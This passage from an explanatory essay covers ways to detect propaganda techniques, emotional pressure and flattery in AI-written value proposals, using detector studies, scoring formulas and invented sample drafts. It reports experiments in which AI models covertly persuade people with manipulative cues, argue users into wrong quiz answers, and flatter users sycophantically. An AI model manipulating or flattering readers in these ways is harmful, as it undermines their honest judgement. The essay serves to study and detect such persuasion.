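| False dilemma or no choice | Two options presented as the only ones, or a single permitted course of action | "Either AI follows this rule or people lose control." |
| Appeal to fear | Support for an idea through anxiety about the alternative | "Without this rule, no family is safe." |
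| Exaggeration or minimization | Making something seem bigger, better, worse or less important than it is | "This is the most humane principle ever written." |

The bandwagon label needs special care in a collective process. Piskorski and colleagues give the example of a Bulgarian politician citing a survey in which 78% of citizens opposed sending weapons to Ukraine. A proposal that reports how many participants supported a principle has the same form, but readers may need to know the level of support.

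Other techniques, such as whataboutism, straw man, guilt by association and attacks on a person's reputation, hardly apply to most value proposals because they require an opponent. They become relevant when a proposal compares its principle with rival principles, which it can caricature. Repetition is a poor marker because a careful statement of principles repeats its key terms to keep their meaning fixed. Intentional vagueness is on both the 2019 list and the list of 25, and it could certainly occur in a proposal. But it needs a different kind of measurement, because classifiers trained by Piskorski and colleagues almost never detected it, with F1 scores of 0.08 in Bulgarian and zero in Polish and Russian.

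### Choosing the unit of text

Anyone running a detector has to decide which unit of text to label, which kind of model to use, how to check it against human judgement, and how to count the results.

Labelling phrases is the most informative option, because the reader sees exactly which words caused the flag. In the articles that Da San Martino and colleagues collected, the average labelled fragment was 47 characters long, under half the length of an average sentence. A detector seldom marks precisely the same characters as the annotators, so the researchers gave partial credit:

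P = (1/|S|) Σ |s ∩ t| / |s|

R = (1/|T|) Σ |s ∩ t| / |t|

S is the set of fragments the detector marked, and T is the set the annotators marked. The sums run over pairs s and t with the same label, and |s ∩ t| is the number of characters they share. Suppose the annotators label "honour human dignity" (20 characters) as loaded language and the detector marks only "human dignity" (13 characters) with the same label. Precision is 1, recall is 0.65, and F1 is 0.79. If the detector had labelled the phrase as flag-waving, it would have scored zero.

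The best model of Da San Martino and colleagues reached an F1 of only 0.23 on this task. On the simpler task of detecting whether a sentence contained any technique, it reached 0.61, compared with 0.39 for flagging every sentence.

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) found an even larger jump with the same collection of articles. They trained detectors for six techniques that together account for 75% of the collection's labels: name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimization. Detecting phrases gave an F1 of 0.30, while classifying sentences, with a separate classifier for each technique, gave an average F1 of 0.82.

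Part of that gain comes from an easier task, since a sentence classifier does not have to find where a phrase begins and ends. The scoring also seems to have helped. For name-calling, the reported precision is 0.86, the recall 0.85 and the F1 0.84. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and cannot be lower than both, so these figures must be averages over sentences with the technique and sentences without it. They therefore include the detector's accuracy on sentences without the technique, which the usual F1 leaves out. Choosing common techniques matters too. Piskorski and colleagues trained sentence classifiers for all 25 techniques, including rare ones, and their average F1 was 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian.

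Sentences are still the sensible unit for analyzing a value proposal, because a reader can easily check a flagged sentence and a detector has enough text to work with. A sentence-level detector will miss techniques that build up over several sentences, which is why Jose and colleagues left out repetition.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that researchers have trained further on labelled examples. The alternative, called zero-shot use, is to give a general-purpose model definitions of the propaganda techniques, without examples, and ask it to apply them. This takes an afternoon to set up but produces many false positives.

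*Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3, the definitions and 200 news sentences. Human annotators had found a technique in half of the sentences. The models caught 90% to 97% of those but also flagged 39% to 56% of the others. Letting several models read one another's answers did not beat the best single model. On tweets, GPT-4o did better when it settled disagreements between two people than when it worked alone (an F1 of 0.84 against 0.76). The same two people had helped to produce the reference labels, so some of that improvement came from the overlap.

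In the 2025 Slavic competition, detecting that a paragraph contained a persuasion technique was much easier than identifying which one. *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025) describes a system of prompted OpenAI models that finished in the top two on the harder task. Across five languages, it scored an F1 of 0.62 to 0.83 for deciding whether a paragraph contained any of the 25 techniques, and 0.29 to 0.44 for identifying which. The detection scores are less impressive than they look because techniques are so common. In the part of the competition's material that Piskorski and colleagues describe, 46% to 59% of sentences contain one, so flagging every sentence would score 0.63 to 0.74. The share is probably higher among paragraphs, which are usually longer.

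Fine-tuning generally helps. *Transformer-Based Detection of Propaganda Techniques in a Low-Resource Language* (Rizgelienė, Zaranka and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned classifiers with a prompted GPT-5.3 on nine techniques in Lithuanian news. The fine-tuned classifiers averaged 0.58 when they judged every sentence and 0.61 when another model first picked out the suspicious passages. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.54 with definitions alone and 0.53 with ten examples added. A single classifier trained on all the techniques at once did worst, at around 0.40, perhaps because the techniques often overlap in that collection.

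These averages also include credit for correctly leaving sentences unflagged. If a technique occurs in 3% of sentences, a model that never flags it gets 0.49, so a score of 0.54 is only slightly better than detecting nothing. The advantage of fine-tuning also varied by technique. On four of the nine techniques, GPT-5.3 without examples beat the classifiers that judged every sentence. It did best on comparisons with Hitler or Stalin, which use unmistakable vocabulary.

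A small amount of training data can improve a model's ability to classify propaganda. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 210 tweets about the war in Ukraine, and every model improved. Qwen3 achieved the best result, with its F1, weighted by how common each category was, rising from 0.48 to 0.69.

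None of these collections contains value proposals. A practical approach would be to prompt a model to flag propaganda techniques, have people correct its flags on a few hundred sentences from real proposals, and fine-tune a classifier on the corrected labels. It is unknown whether 210 examples would be enough for this kind of text.

### How far annotators agree

Every score so far measures agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about these techniques. Da San Martino and colleagues had professional annotators work in pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance, the pairs scored 0.30 and 0.34 on which fragments contained a technique, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the name of the technique also had to match. In most disagreements, one annotator had marked something the other had not. The annotators then discussed these cases with a third person and kept 53%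 of the 11,122 instances that only one of them had marked.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance in a simple way:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two annotators read 100 sentences and each marks 20 as loaded language, with ten sentences marked by both, they agree on those ten and on the 70 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.80. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the sentences, which makes kappa 0.375.

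Suppose a detector copies the first annotator perfectly and a researcher tests it against the second. It gets ten flags right, raises ten false ones and misses ten sentences, for an F1 of 0.50. That score looks mediocre even though the detector is as good as a trained person. A detector trained on labels a team agreed on after discussion can score higher, but it has learned that team's consensus, and another team might have reached a different one.

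Stähelin and colleagues provide some evidence that models score higher when annotators agree more. They labelled tweets under two schemes, one with an agreement (kappa) of 0.59 and the other with 0.31. Models scored higher under the scheme with better agreement in 15 of 16 comparisons when every category counted equally, but in only 10 of 16 when common categories counted for more.

Annotators could well agree less on value proposals than on news. In their early trials, Da San Martino and colleagues noticed that ordinary annotators rarely recognized propaganda when it expressed views they shared. Someone who cares about human dignity may read "AI must honour human dignity" as a plain statement of fact. It would be wise to recruit annotators who disagree about the principle, and to record how well their labels agree before they discuss anything.

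### Testing a detector on AI-written text

Jose and colleagues checked their detectors on 200 news articles written by Llama 3.1. Three annotators marked the techniques, and the researchers compared the counts per article. The table gives the results as ranges of kappa, next to the F1 for the original news sentences.

| Technique | F1 on news sentences | Annotators with each other | Detector with annotators |
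|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Name-calling | 0.84 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.92 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimization | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.76 | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

The team dropped doubt from its analysis because agreement was so poor. The flag-waving detector was the best of the six on news written by people but one of the weakest on Llama's articles, even though the annotators agreed with one another well. F1 and kappa are different scales, so only the detector's ranks can be compared, but the drop in rank suggests that a detector can perform much worse when the kind of text changes. A value proposal is even less like human-written news than Llama's articles were.

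Jose and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge whole articles, using 485 propaganda articles and 359 others, and it reached an F1 of 0.98. However, 350 of the propaganda articles and only 13 of the others came from the collection of Da San Martino and colleagues, while the rest came from a second collection. A rule that labeled only the articles from the first collection as propaganda would have scored 0.83. The classifier must have learned more than which collection an article came from, because it also agreed closely with the three annotators on Llama's articles (a kappa of 0.86 to 0.97).

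The researchers then had three models write propaganda and neutral news on the same kinds of topics. The classifier flagged 99% of the propaganda from GPT-4o, 77% from Llama 3.1 and 99% from Mistral Small 3. It also flagged 14.4% of Llama's neutral articles and 24.5% of Mistral's, but none of GPT-4o's.

The high detection rates come from blatant cases, in which the models had instructions to take an extreme viewpoint, use a passionate and urgent tone, and leave out opposing views. A developer who selects drafts for the approval they get gives no such instructions, and persuasion that a model has rewritten to be subtle is much harder to detect. The false flags on neutral articles are more worrying, because the models had instructions to remove emotional language and present all sides. The neutral Llama articles that the classifier flagged contained 2.6 techniques on average, compared with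 2.2 in those it passed, so a small difference may be enough to get a borderline text flagged.

Counts also depend heavily on the drafting model. GPT-4o's propaganda used flag-waving about three times as often as human propaganda did, and appeals to fear about four times as often. When Jose and colleagues trained Llama to prefer neutral articles, the average number of techniques in its propaganda fell from 24.1 per article to as few as 1.8. A low count may therefore reflect the model's general training rather than how someone produced this draft, which is another reason to take control drafts from the same model.

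Longer texts get more flags, so it is better to compare the share of sentences flagged for each technique. False flags also add up across techniques. If seven detectors each wrongly flag 5% of the sentences that don't use their technique, a 30-sentence proposal with no techniques would get ten or eleven flags on average. If the errors were independent, about 30% of its sentences would have at least one flag.

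### PLAIN and MARKED, technique by technique

The invented drafts about telling painful truths are short enough to label by hand. PLAIN reads "An AI system should tell a user a painful truth when asked directly, even if the user will be distressed." MARKED reads "Thoughtful people like you already know that AI must honour human dignity. Only a future guided by truth and compassion can protect our children."

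| Technique | PLAIN | MARKED |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | None | Clear: "honour human dignity", "protect our children" |
| Virtue words | None | Clear: "dignity", "truth and compassion" |
| Flag-waving | None | Arguable: "Thoughtful people like you" appeals to pride in a group, but not a national or political one |
| Bandwagon | None | Arguable: "already know" implies agreement among thoughtful people, not among everyone |
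| False dilemma or no choice | Arguable: "should" prescribes a single action | Clear: "Only a future guided by…" |
| Appeal to fear | None | Arguable: "protect our children" hints at a danger without naming it |
| Exaggeration | None | Arguable: the safety of all children supposedly depends on one approach |

A strict annotator finds three techniques in MARKED and none in PLAIN, while a generous one finds seven and one. Both find clearly more in MARKED, but the gap between annotators is as large as many differences one might want to detect. None of the 25 labels covers praise of the reader, which is the most obvious feature of MARKED.

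QUIET, which suggests that AI systems "might balance honesty with kindness", contains two virtue words and no other technique on the list, even though a reward model selected it from sixteen candidates in one version of the story. DENSE cites surveys in which most patients wanted their full prognosis, so a strict reading of the definitions could label it an appeal to popularity, but a check against the list would miss its omissions.

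### Why ordinary moral language triggers false flags

A hospital might put this sentence in its code of ethics: "An AI system must respect the dignity of a patient who asks for the truth." It doesn't flatter or threaten anyone, and it gives a reason of sorts for frankness. Someone who applied the lists of techniques literally could still flag it three times. "Must" fits what Da San Martino and colleagues call dictatorship, the extreme form of the false dilemma, which tells the audience exactly what to do and rules out every other choice. "Dignity" has strong positive associations, so it could count as loaded language. Together with "truth", it also makes the sentence an appeal to values.

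These flags are predictions, but detectors have made very similar mistakes on real sentences. The flag-waving classifier of Jose and colleagues reacted to phrases such as "our community" and "our state" in any context, including a message from someone praying for their state after an earthquake. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model labelled an invitation to fill in a poll as loaded language because the news outlet's name, Freedom Outpost, contained the word "freedom". Another sentence wrongly flagged was "Each Carmel has its own spirit, its own tempo, its own feel", which describes religious communities. The model's explanation was that such words carry a spiritual charge meant to move the reader. Loaded language was the label these models most often gave to neutral sentences by mistake.

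Training on news makes such errors likely. Reporters seldom write "must" or "dignity" in their own voice, so in a news collection these words appear mostly in opinion pieces, quotations and propaganda. Of the 451 articles that Da San Martino and colleagues collected, 372 came from 13 outlets that a media-rating website had judged propagandistic. Of those, 133 came from Freedom Outpost and 33 from the Remnant, a traditionalist Catholic publication. A detector trained on this material therefore learns much of its moral and religious vocabulary from sentences that annotators marked. One of the researchers' examples of the black-and-white fallacy is a quotation from Pope Francis that includes the words "If we do not oppose evil, we tacitly feed it," which many people would accept as a moral principle.

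A classifier trained to find loaded language in news may not detect persuasion optimization in value proposals. Suppose "dignity" occurs in 2% of the news sentences that annotators marked as loaded and in 0.2% of the rest. The word is ten times as common in loaded sentences, so the classifier learns to rely on it. In value proposals, "dignity" might occur in 10% of sentences, whether or not anyone optimized the draft. The classifier would then flag optimized and unoptimized drafts equally often, so its flags wouldn't help tell them apart.

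A more accurate classifier does not solve this problem. On Polish parliamentary debates, the classifier of Piskorski and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.61 for appeals to values. This was one of its two best results, although the test included only 19 such sentences. If it performed just as well on value proposals, it would flag nearly every proposal, and would be correct under the definition.

The remedy is to teach the detector what ordinary moral writing looks like. In experiments by Stähelin and colleagues, models treated words such as "Nazi" and "genocide" as signs of propaganda even in neutral reports about the war, but did so much less often after fine-tuning. A detector for value proposals would be fine-tuned on professional codes of ethics, principles that people wrote without expecting a vote, and control drafts. Annotators would first label these texts so that the detector learns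 to flag "must" in a threat but not in a plain rule. If the detector still flags a technique about as often in control drafts as in optimized ones, that technique should be dropped from the count, as Jose and colleagues did with the technique "doubt".

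## Telling emotional pressure from moral language

Training a detector on ordinary codes of ethics can stop it from flagging "dignity" in a plain rule, but it doesn't settle how to treat a passage that moves the reader. A proposal about how AI systems should talk to dying patients will probably mention death, and a reader who feels nothing at that point may have missed something. Anyone judging the draft therefore has to decide whether the subject warrants the feeling.

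### Whether an appeal to emotion bypasses reason

Near the start of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle objects to stirring up a juror's anger or pity, comparing it to bending a carpenter's rule before using it. Logic textbooks still list appeals to fear and pity as fallacies, though usually only when the feeling is irrelevant to the conclusion or out of proportion to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it is hard to turn this suspicion into a definition of manipulation. If "bypassing reason" means leaving no room for deliberation, the definition covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, but not a guilt trip. If it means any influence that isn't rational, the definition covers even dressing up for a job interview. And if "reason" is broad enough to include some appeals to emotion, the definition no longer answers the original question of which appeals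 are manipulative.

The opposing view also goes back to Aristotle. Later in the *Rhetoric* he treats emotions as responses to how things appear. Fear responds to a harm that seems to be coming, and pity to suffering that seems undeserved. Cognitive theories of emotion develop this idea. On these theories, an emotion contains or depends on a judgment, so it can be right or wrong about its object. Fear of a dog is mistaken if the dog is harmless. Likewise, a person who reads about undeserved suffering and feels no compassion may have overlooked a reason to act.

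Feelings can outlast the judgments that would justify them. Some people fear flying even though they know it is safe. A text could likewise frighten readers without giving them any belief that justifies the fear. This is an objection to the claim that every emotion is a judgment, but it doesn't show that emotions never respond to reasons.

Both sides can accept that some emotions fit their situation and others don't. Robert Noggle's 1996 version of the trickery account is based on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle also holds that beliefs fall short of an ideal when they are false, as does attention when it dwells on something less relevant to the choice.

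Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle and Claudia Mills hold that manipulators try to produce what they themselves regard as a fault. Jason Hanna holds that the fault has to be real, whatever the influencer thinks. Hanna's version is more practical for AI-written drafts because a reader can compare the fear in a text with the facts, but can't easily establish how much fear a language model regards as excessive.

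### Testing proportion and removal

This suggests two questions to ask about any passage that presses on the reader's feelings:

- **Proportion:** Which fact stated in the text would make this feeling appropriate, and is the feeling about as strong as that fact warrants?
- **Removal:** If someone rewrites the passage in neutral words and keeps every fact, does it still give a reason for the principle?

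A fifth invented draft on painful truths shows how the questions work.

- TENDER: "A dying woman who asks how long she has, and hears only comforting words, may never say goodbye to her children. An AI system should tell a user a painful truth when asked directly."

TENDER and MARKED both mention children. In TENDER, the sadness comes from a specific harm it describes. A neutral version would still give a reason for frankness, because people who don't know they are dying may miss the chance to say goodbye to their families. MARKED says that only a future guided by truth and compassion "can protect our children", but doesn't name a danger. Its neutral version says only that AI systems should be truthful and compassionate, without giving a reason.

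TENDER could still fail if nearly every such patient soon hears the truth from a doctor, because the scene would then be rare and the draft would give it too much weight. Judging proportion often requires a fact that the text leaves out, such as how common the harm is.

Readers will also disagree about whether emotional language is in proportion to the risk. "Without this rule, no family is safe" seems absurd to someone who thinks the risk is tiny and restrained to someone who expects a catastrophe. Asking about proportion is still useful because it shifts the dispute from tone to how likely the harm is, which people can investigate.

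Defenders of emotion would point out that the neutral rewrite used in the removal question can delete part of the reason. "The patient experienced a suboptimal farewell" is calmer than TENDER, but it hides what was bad about the event. The rewrite should keep facts about what people suffer and remove only the wording that pushes the reader towards a reaction.

Some moral claims don't rest on any further fact. "Cruelty is wrong" may be the starting point of an argument, so it would be unfair to ask which fact supports it. It makes more sense to ask the drafter for a concrete case in which the principle matters.

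Passing both questions doesn't clear a draft. DENSE puts no pressure on the reader's feelings and would pass easily, despite its omissions.

### Rewriting passages with less emotion

Language models can do the rewriting. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) started from 250 pairs of English and German arguments. Each pair had one emotional and one unemotional argument for the same side of the same topic. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to evoke less feeling and the unemotional one to evoke more. Crowdworkers gave a sample of 50 rewrites an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the original content.

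Readers compared each version of an argument with the other argument in the pair and said which was more convincing, or that both were equal. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, because their answers might then have depended on their opinions about whether emotion should count. If an argument beat its partner before the rewrite and lost to it afterwards, the change in emotion was presumably the reason.

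The ranking stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. When it changed, the direction depended on the kind of text. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by eight percentage points on average. In arguments from an English online portal, it helped and hurt in roughly 18% of cases each. In a collection of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, more emotion made an argument less convincing in 30% of cases and more convincing in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that those topics called for factual evidence.

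An argument much stronger than its partner can lose some force and still rank higher, so an unchanged ranking doesn't mean that the emotion had no effect. The study also didn't separate justified emotions from unjustified ones, or fear from joy. It shows that the rewriting method works, but not which emotional passages are manipulative.

The removal question also differs slightly from what Chen and Eger measured, which was whether readers remained convinced. Someone judging a value proposal needs to know whether a reason remains. Readers could keep their opinion of MARKED after a neutral rewrite because they already agreed with it.

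Replacing the readers with a model would be risky. Eleven language models, the strongest being GPT-4o, made the same comparisons. Like people, most of them usually kept their ranking. But they predicted individual human verdicts poorly. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.49 on a task with three possible answers, which is at best somewhat better than guessing.

### What word lists count

A long proposal, or a few hundred control drafts, is too much text to examine by hand, so researchers often start with word lists. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) measures the share of a text's words that fall into categories such as anger or positive emotion. NRC-VAD rates individual words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. Moral-emotion lexicons list words that express both a moral judgment and a feeling, such as "cruel" or "shameful".

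Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, combined LIWC, NRC-VAD and other lists with simple rules to measure 55 features of a text, grouped into 15 dimensions such as evidence, sentiment, politeness, and scarcity and urgency. Many of the features use this formula:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Here r is the number of matching words per 100 words. Two matches per 100 give a score of 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so further matches barely raise the score. The main advantage of this method is that anyone can see which words produced a score.

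This transparency also makes the weaknesses easy to see. Suppose an emotion list contains "painful", "distressed", "honour" and "compassion". PLAIN, the rule that an AI system should tell a user a painful truth "even if the user will be distressed", has two matches in 20 words, or 10 per 100. MARKED has two in 24, or 8.3 per 100. The formula gives PLAIN 0.993 and MARKED 0.984, so the frank rule gets a slightly higher emotion score than the flattering slogan. Both scores are close to the maximum because even two matches produce a high rate in a short text.

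PLAIN scores high because the list counts emotion words regardless of whose feelings they describe. "Distressed", for example, describes the user and puts no pressure on the reader. The list also misses a sentence like "You will have to explain this vote to your grandchildren", which is plainly meant to make the reader feel guilty but contains no emotion word. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their lists and rules work poorly on irony, implicit framing and arguments that span several sentences.

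In an encouraging validation test, annotators compared a text that scored high on a dimension with one that scored low, and picked the high-scoring text as the stronger example in 86.2% of 289 comparisons. Borderline texts would be harder to judge, and a word list cannot measure whether a feeling is proportionate. The list is best used to find passages for a person to read.

### Asking a model about named cues

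A language model can use context, so it can recognize the remark about grandchildren as an appeal to guilt. Akbulut and colleagues prompted a model with a few examples and had it judge which of the eight cues appeared in Gemini's responses. The results depend heavily on how the researchers defined those cues. The table summarizes the definitions and gives invented examples of fair sentences that a literal reading could wrongly flag.

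| Cue | Must the appeal be false or excessive? | Fair sentence the definition could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Yes: an exaggerated or invented danger | None, if the danger is real and accurately described |
| False promises | Yes: a very unlikely reward that the speaker can't ensure | None, if the promise is realistic |
| Othering and maligning | Partly: blame must be unfair, but negative traits need not be false | "The companies that hid these risks acted badly." |
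| False urgency or scarcity | Only the name implies it | "The group must choose a rule before Monday's launch." |
| Appeal to guilt | No | "Staying silent while someone is harmed is wrong." |
| Social conformity pressure | No | "An AI system should meet the standards we expect of doctors." |
| Doubt in the environment | No | "News reports on this question are often wrong." |
| Doubt in one's own perception | No | "People often misjudge how they would take bad news." |

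The definition of fear already covers whether the emotion is proportionate, but the definition of guilt doesn't. A judge that applies the guilt definition literally could flag any statement that certain conduct is wrong, and most value proposals contain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral choice may not be manipulative at all. For value proposals, the guilt cue should therefore apply only when the guilt is undeserved or excessive.

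On clear examples, the judge had an accuracy of 0.948, precision of 0.928 and recall of 0.938 against labels from two to five outside experts. Akbulut and colleagues then built a harder test from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out obvious negatives. Against labels from two people, accuracy fell to 0.573 and precision to 0.699, so about three in ten flags were wrong according to those labels.

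The human labels were themselves unreliable. The researchers measured agreement on a small sample of hard cases with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Even the higher value is very low, but the researchers took the difference as a sign that the judge's view of the cues was more stable, if conservative, than that of laypeople, which may be right.

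Value proposals are about right and wrong, so they probably resemble the hard cases more than the clear ones, and the high accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well a judge would do on them. A more useful procedure would have the judge quote each passage it flags, name the feeling, and identify the stated fact that might justify it. A person could then check the fact and ask the removal question.

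### When a covert persuader shows few cues

Even a perfect judge would miss much of the persuasion in these experiments, because only 8.8% of Gemini's policy responses contained a cue when it had a covert goal alone. In that condition, the model's instructions also prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation, which may have lowered this percentage.

If cues occurred independently at that rate, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one, and each conversation had at least five exchanges. The explicit instruction to use cues raised the rate to 30.3%, which would increase the share to 84%. A value proposal is a single text, so a detector has fewer chances to catch a cue unless the same system has written many proposals.

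The control group in the human experiments read cards, so those experiments had no comparison with a model that had no persuasive goal. Akbulut and colleagues made that comparison in simulated conversations, with another language model playing the participant. Cues appeared in 64.5% of responses from the model with explicit instructions, 22.3% from the covert persuader and 1.9% from a model that simply helped the participant decide.

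The covert persuader used cues almost twelve times as often as the helper. Finding a cue was informative, but not finding one was much less so, because 78% of the covert persuader's responses had none, compared with 98% of the helper's. The ratio may not carry over to real readers, because the covert persuader's cue rate was two and a half times as high with simulated participants as with real ones.

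Doubt about one's environment was relatively prominent among the helper's few cues, perhaps because telling people to question their sources is often good advice.

### Cue counts and influence

The covert persuader changed minds despite its low cue rate. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy position Gemini was promoting, 46% switched sides after talking to the covert persuader, about 49% after talking to the version told to use cues, and 31% after reading the cards. The difference between the two persuaders was not significant. The pattern was similar for signing a petition, with 39% signing after talking to the covert persuader, 40% after talking to the version told to use cues, and 34% after reading the cards.

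Health supplements were an exception. The version with explicit instructions got 55% of opponents to switch, compared with 41% for the covert persuader and 46% for the cards. It is unclear whether the cues explain the difference, because Akbulut and colleagues counted them only in the policy conversations. The covert persuader's instructions not to deceive may also have made it less persuasive. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which further complicates the comparison.

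The earlier correlations for individual cues covered only cues with more than 150 observations. Disparaging an out-group and raising doubts about other people or the media correlated with more change in the model's direction, while appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less.

These correlations could easily mislead. Gemini controlled when each cue appeared, and it may have used guilt or fear when someone was already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the cue and the failure to persuade. The team also had to revise the results after finding an error in its data filtering. An experiment that added guilt to randomly chosen texts would show much more reliably whether guilt affects persuasion.

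A cue count therefore can't show how strongly a proposal will sway readers. Counting cues is still useful, because a proposal that shames its readers treats them badly even if they all vote against it. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish this kind of harm, which comes from the process of trying to persuade, from the harm of an outcome, such as a belief that is bad for the person who holds it.

### Emotional tone and certainty

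*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that emotion is not the source of a model's persuasive advantage. In the study, people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

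Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was widest when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, with quiz takers following Claude 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%.

Liu and colleagues report in their discussion that emotional content had no significant effect on persuasion, but their detailed results show that persuaders with a more positive tone won more compliance. Claude's tone was no more positive than that of the human persuaders, so tone could not explain why Claude did better. The researchers measured tone with a word-based score from negative to positive, which can't separate fear from sadness or guilt because all of them count as negative.

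Claude's more certain language explained part of its lead. It used more maximizers, words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used them more often won more compliance. In the full statistical model, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 of the roughly eight percentage points by which Claude led. However, DeepSeek v3, tested in a follow-up study, used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. The analysis was exploratory and ignored context, and maximizers may simply accompany some other persuasive trait of the models' writing.

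The result suggests adding unqualified certainty to the list of markers, including phrases such as "the only humane rule", which an emotion list might miss. It doesn't show that emotion matters little in value proposals, because quiz questions have correct answers and give people little reason to feel compassion or guilt.

Results from the Persuasion Index give a further reason not to assign emotion a fixed weight, because the features that mattered differed between datasets. Gong and colleagues tested it on judgments of which argument was more convincing, ratings of argument quality, online forum replies that did or didn't change someone's mind, and measured changes of opinion. Logical connection between statements strongly predicted which argument was judged more convincing but had no clear effect in the other three datasets. Sentiment stood out in the quality ratings, and appeals to authority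 stood out in the measured changes of opinion.

Results also varied by topic within the first collection. Stressing future consequences was associated with success in arguments about whether a bad father is better than none, but with failure in arguments about who founded Singapore. The collections differ in audience, topic and definition of success, so comparing them can't show how much of the variation comes from the audience.

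The predictions were also weak. On three of the four collections, the index had a lower F1 than labeling every argument persuasive would have, as estimated from the share of persuasive cases implied by the reported figures. On the measured changes of opinion, for example, the index scored 0.43, compared with about 0.49 for that baseline. It beat the baseline only on the first collection, with 0.77 compared with about 0.65.

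The DeepMind experiments suggest that audiences differ too. Participants in India had significantly different outcomes from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These figures include people who only read cards, so they may partly reflect how each group responds to any information. Still, emotional wording that sways British voters on rail policy may not sway an international panel choosing principles for an AI system.

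## Detecting flattery

Flattery depends on its audience even more than emotional wording does, because a compliment that one reader deserves may be absurd for another. A text can also flatter readers by agreeing with them. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for both praise and agreement when they are meant to please people rather than based on the merits.

### Praise, agreement and attribution

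Open praise compliments the reader, as in "thoughtful people like you". Agreement means adopting an opinion the reader has stated, with or without a compliment. Attribution means presenting the proposal as the reader's own view, as in "this reflects what you already believe". The invented draft MARKED begins with "Thoughtful people like you already know", which combines praise with attribution.

Attribution is the easiest of these to check, because it is a factual claim about the readers. In a process like the Habermas Machine's, "most of you asked for frankness" is an ordinary report if most participants did ask for it. If nobody has asked the readers what they believe, "you already believe this" has no basis, and it makes readers feel inconsistent if they disagree.

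A detector for one form of sycophancy may miss another. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement separately. They could strengthen or weaken each one without affecting the others. Removing compliments from a drafting system may therefore leave its sycophantic agreement unchanged.

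Researchers have studied these forms unevenly. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered models that openly give in to a user's factual error. Only twelve covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and one covered subtler deference to them. Two benchmarks also rank the same models in opposite orders. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual challenges, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic, while ELEPHANT, which measures validation and unchallenged assumptions in personal advice, ranked it as the least. A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids the behaviour measured by the other.

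Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, whereas deference conveyed only through tone or a lack of criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The experts' average rating was very reliable (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's rating was not (0.18). One reader's judgement that a proposal is sycophantic is therefore weak evidence, even if the reader is a specialist.

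### When the audience is a whole public

A proposal written for a whole public can agree with its readers only by repeating opinions they share, and a collective process may have asked for a proposal that reflects those opinions.

Praise is harder to justify in a text for a million strangers than in a teacher's response to a pupil's good answer, because the writer knows of nothing the readers have done to earn it. It may still influence them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their evaluations even when they recognized it as insincere.

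General praise also puts pressure on dissenters. If 70% of readers accept a principle, the phrase "thoughtful people already know this" compliments them and implies that the other 30% are thoughtless. Readers who reject the principle are more likely to notice the implication, which is another reason to include them among the annotators.

### Measuring excess praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how far a chatbot's praise exceeds what the user has earned. A language model marks each sentence that praises the user, the user's effort or the user's answer, and grades its strength. The sum of the grades is the observed praise, P. The warranted praise, W, depends on how much better the user's contribution is than one would expect from that person:

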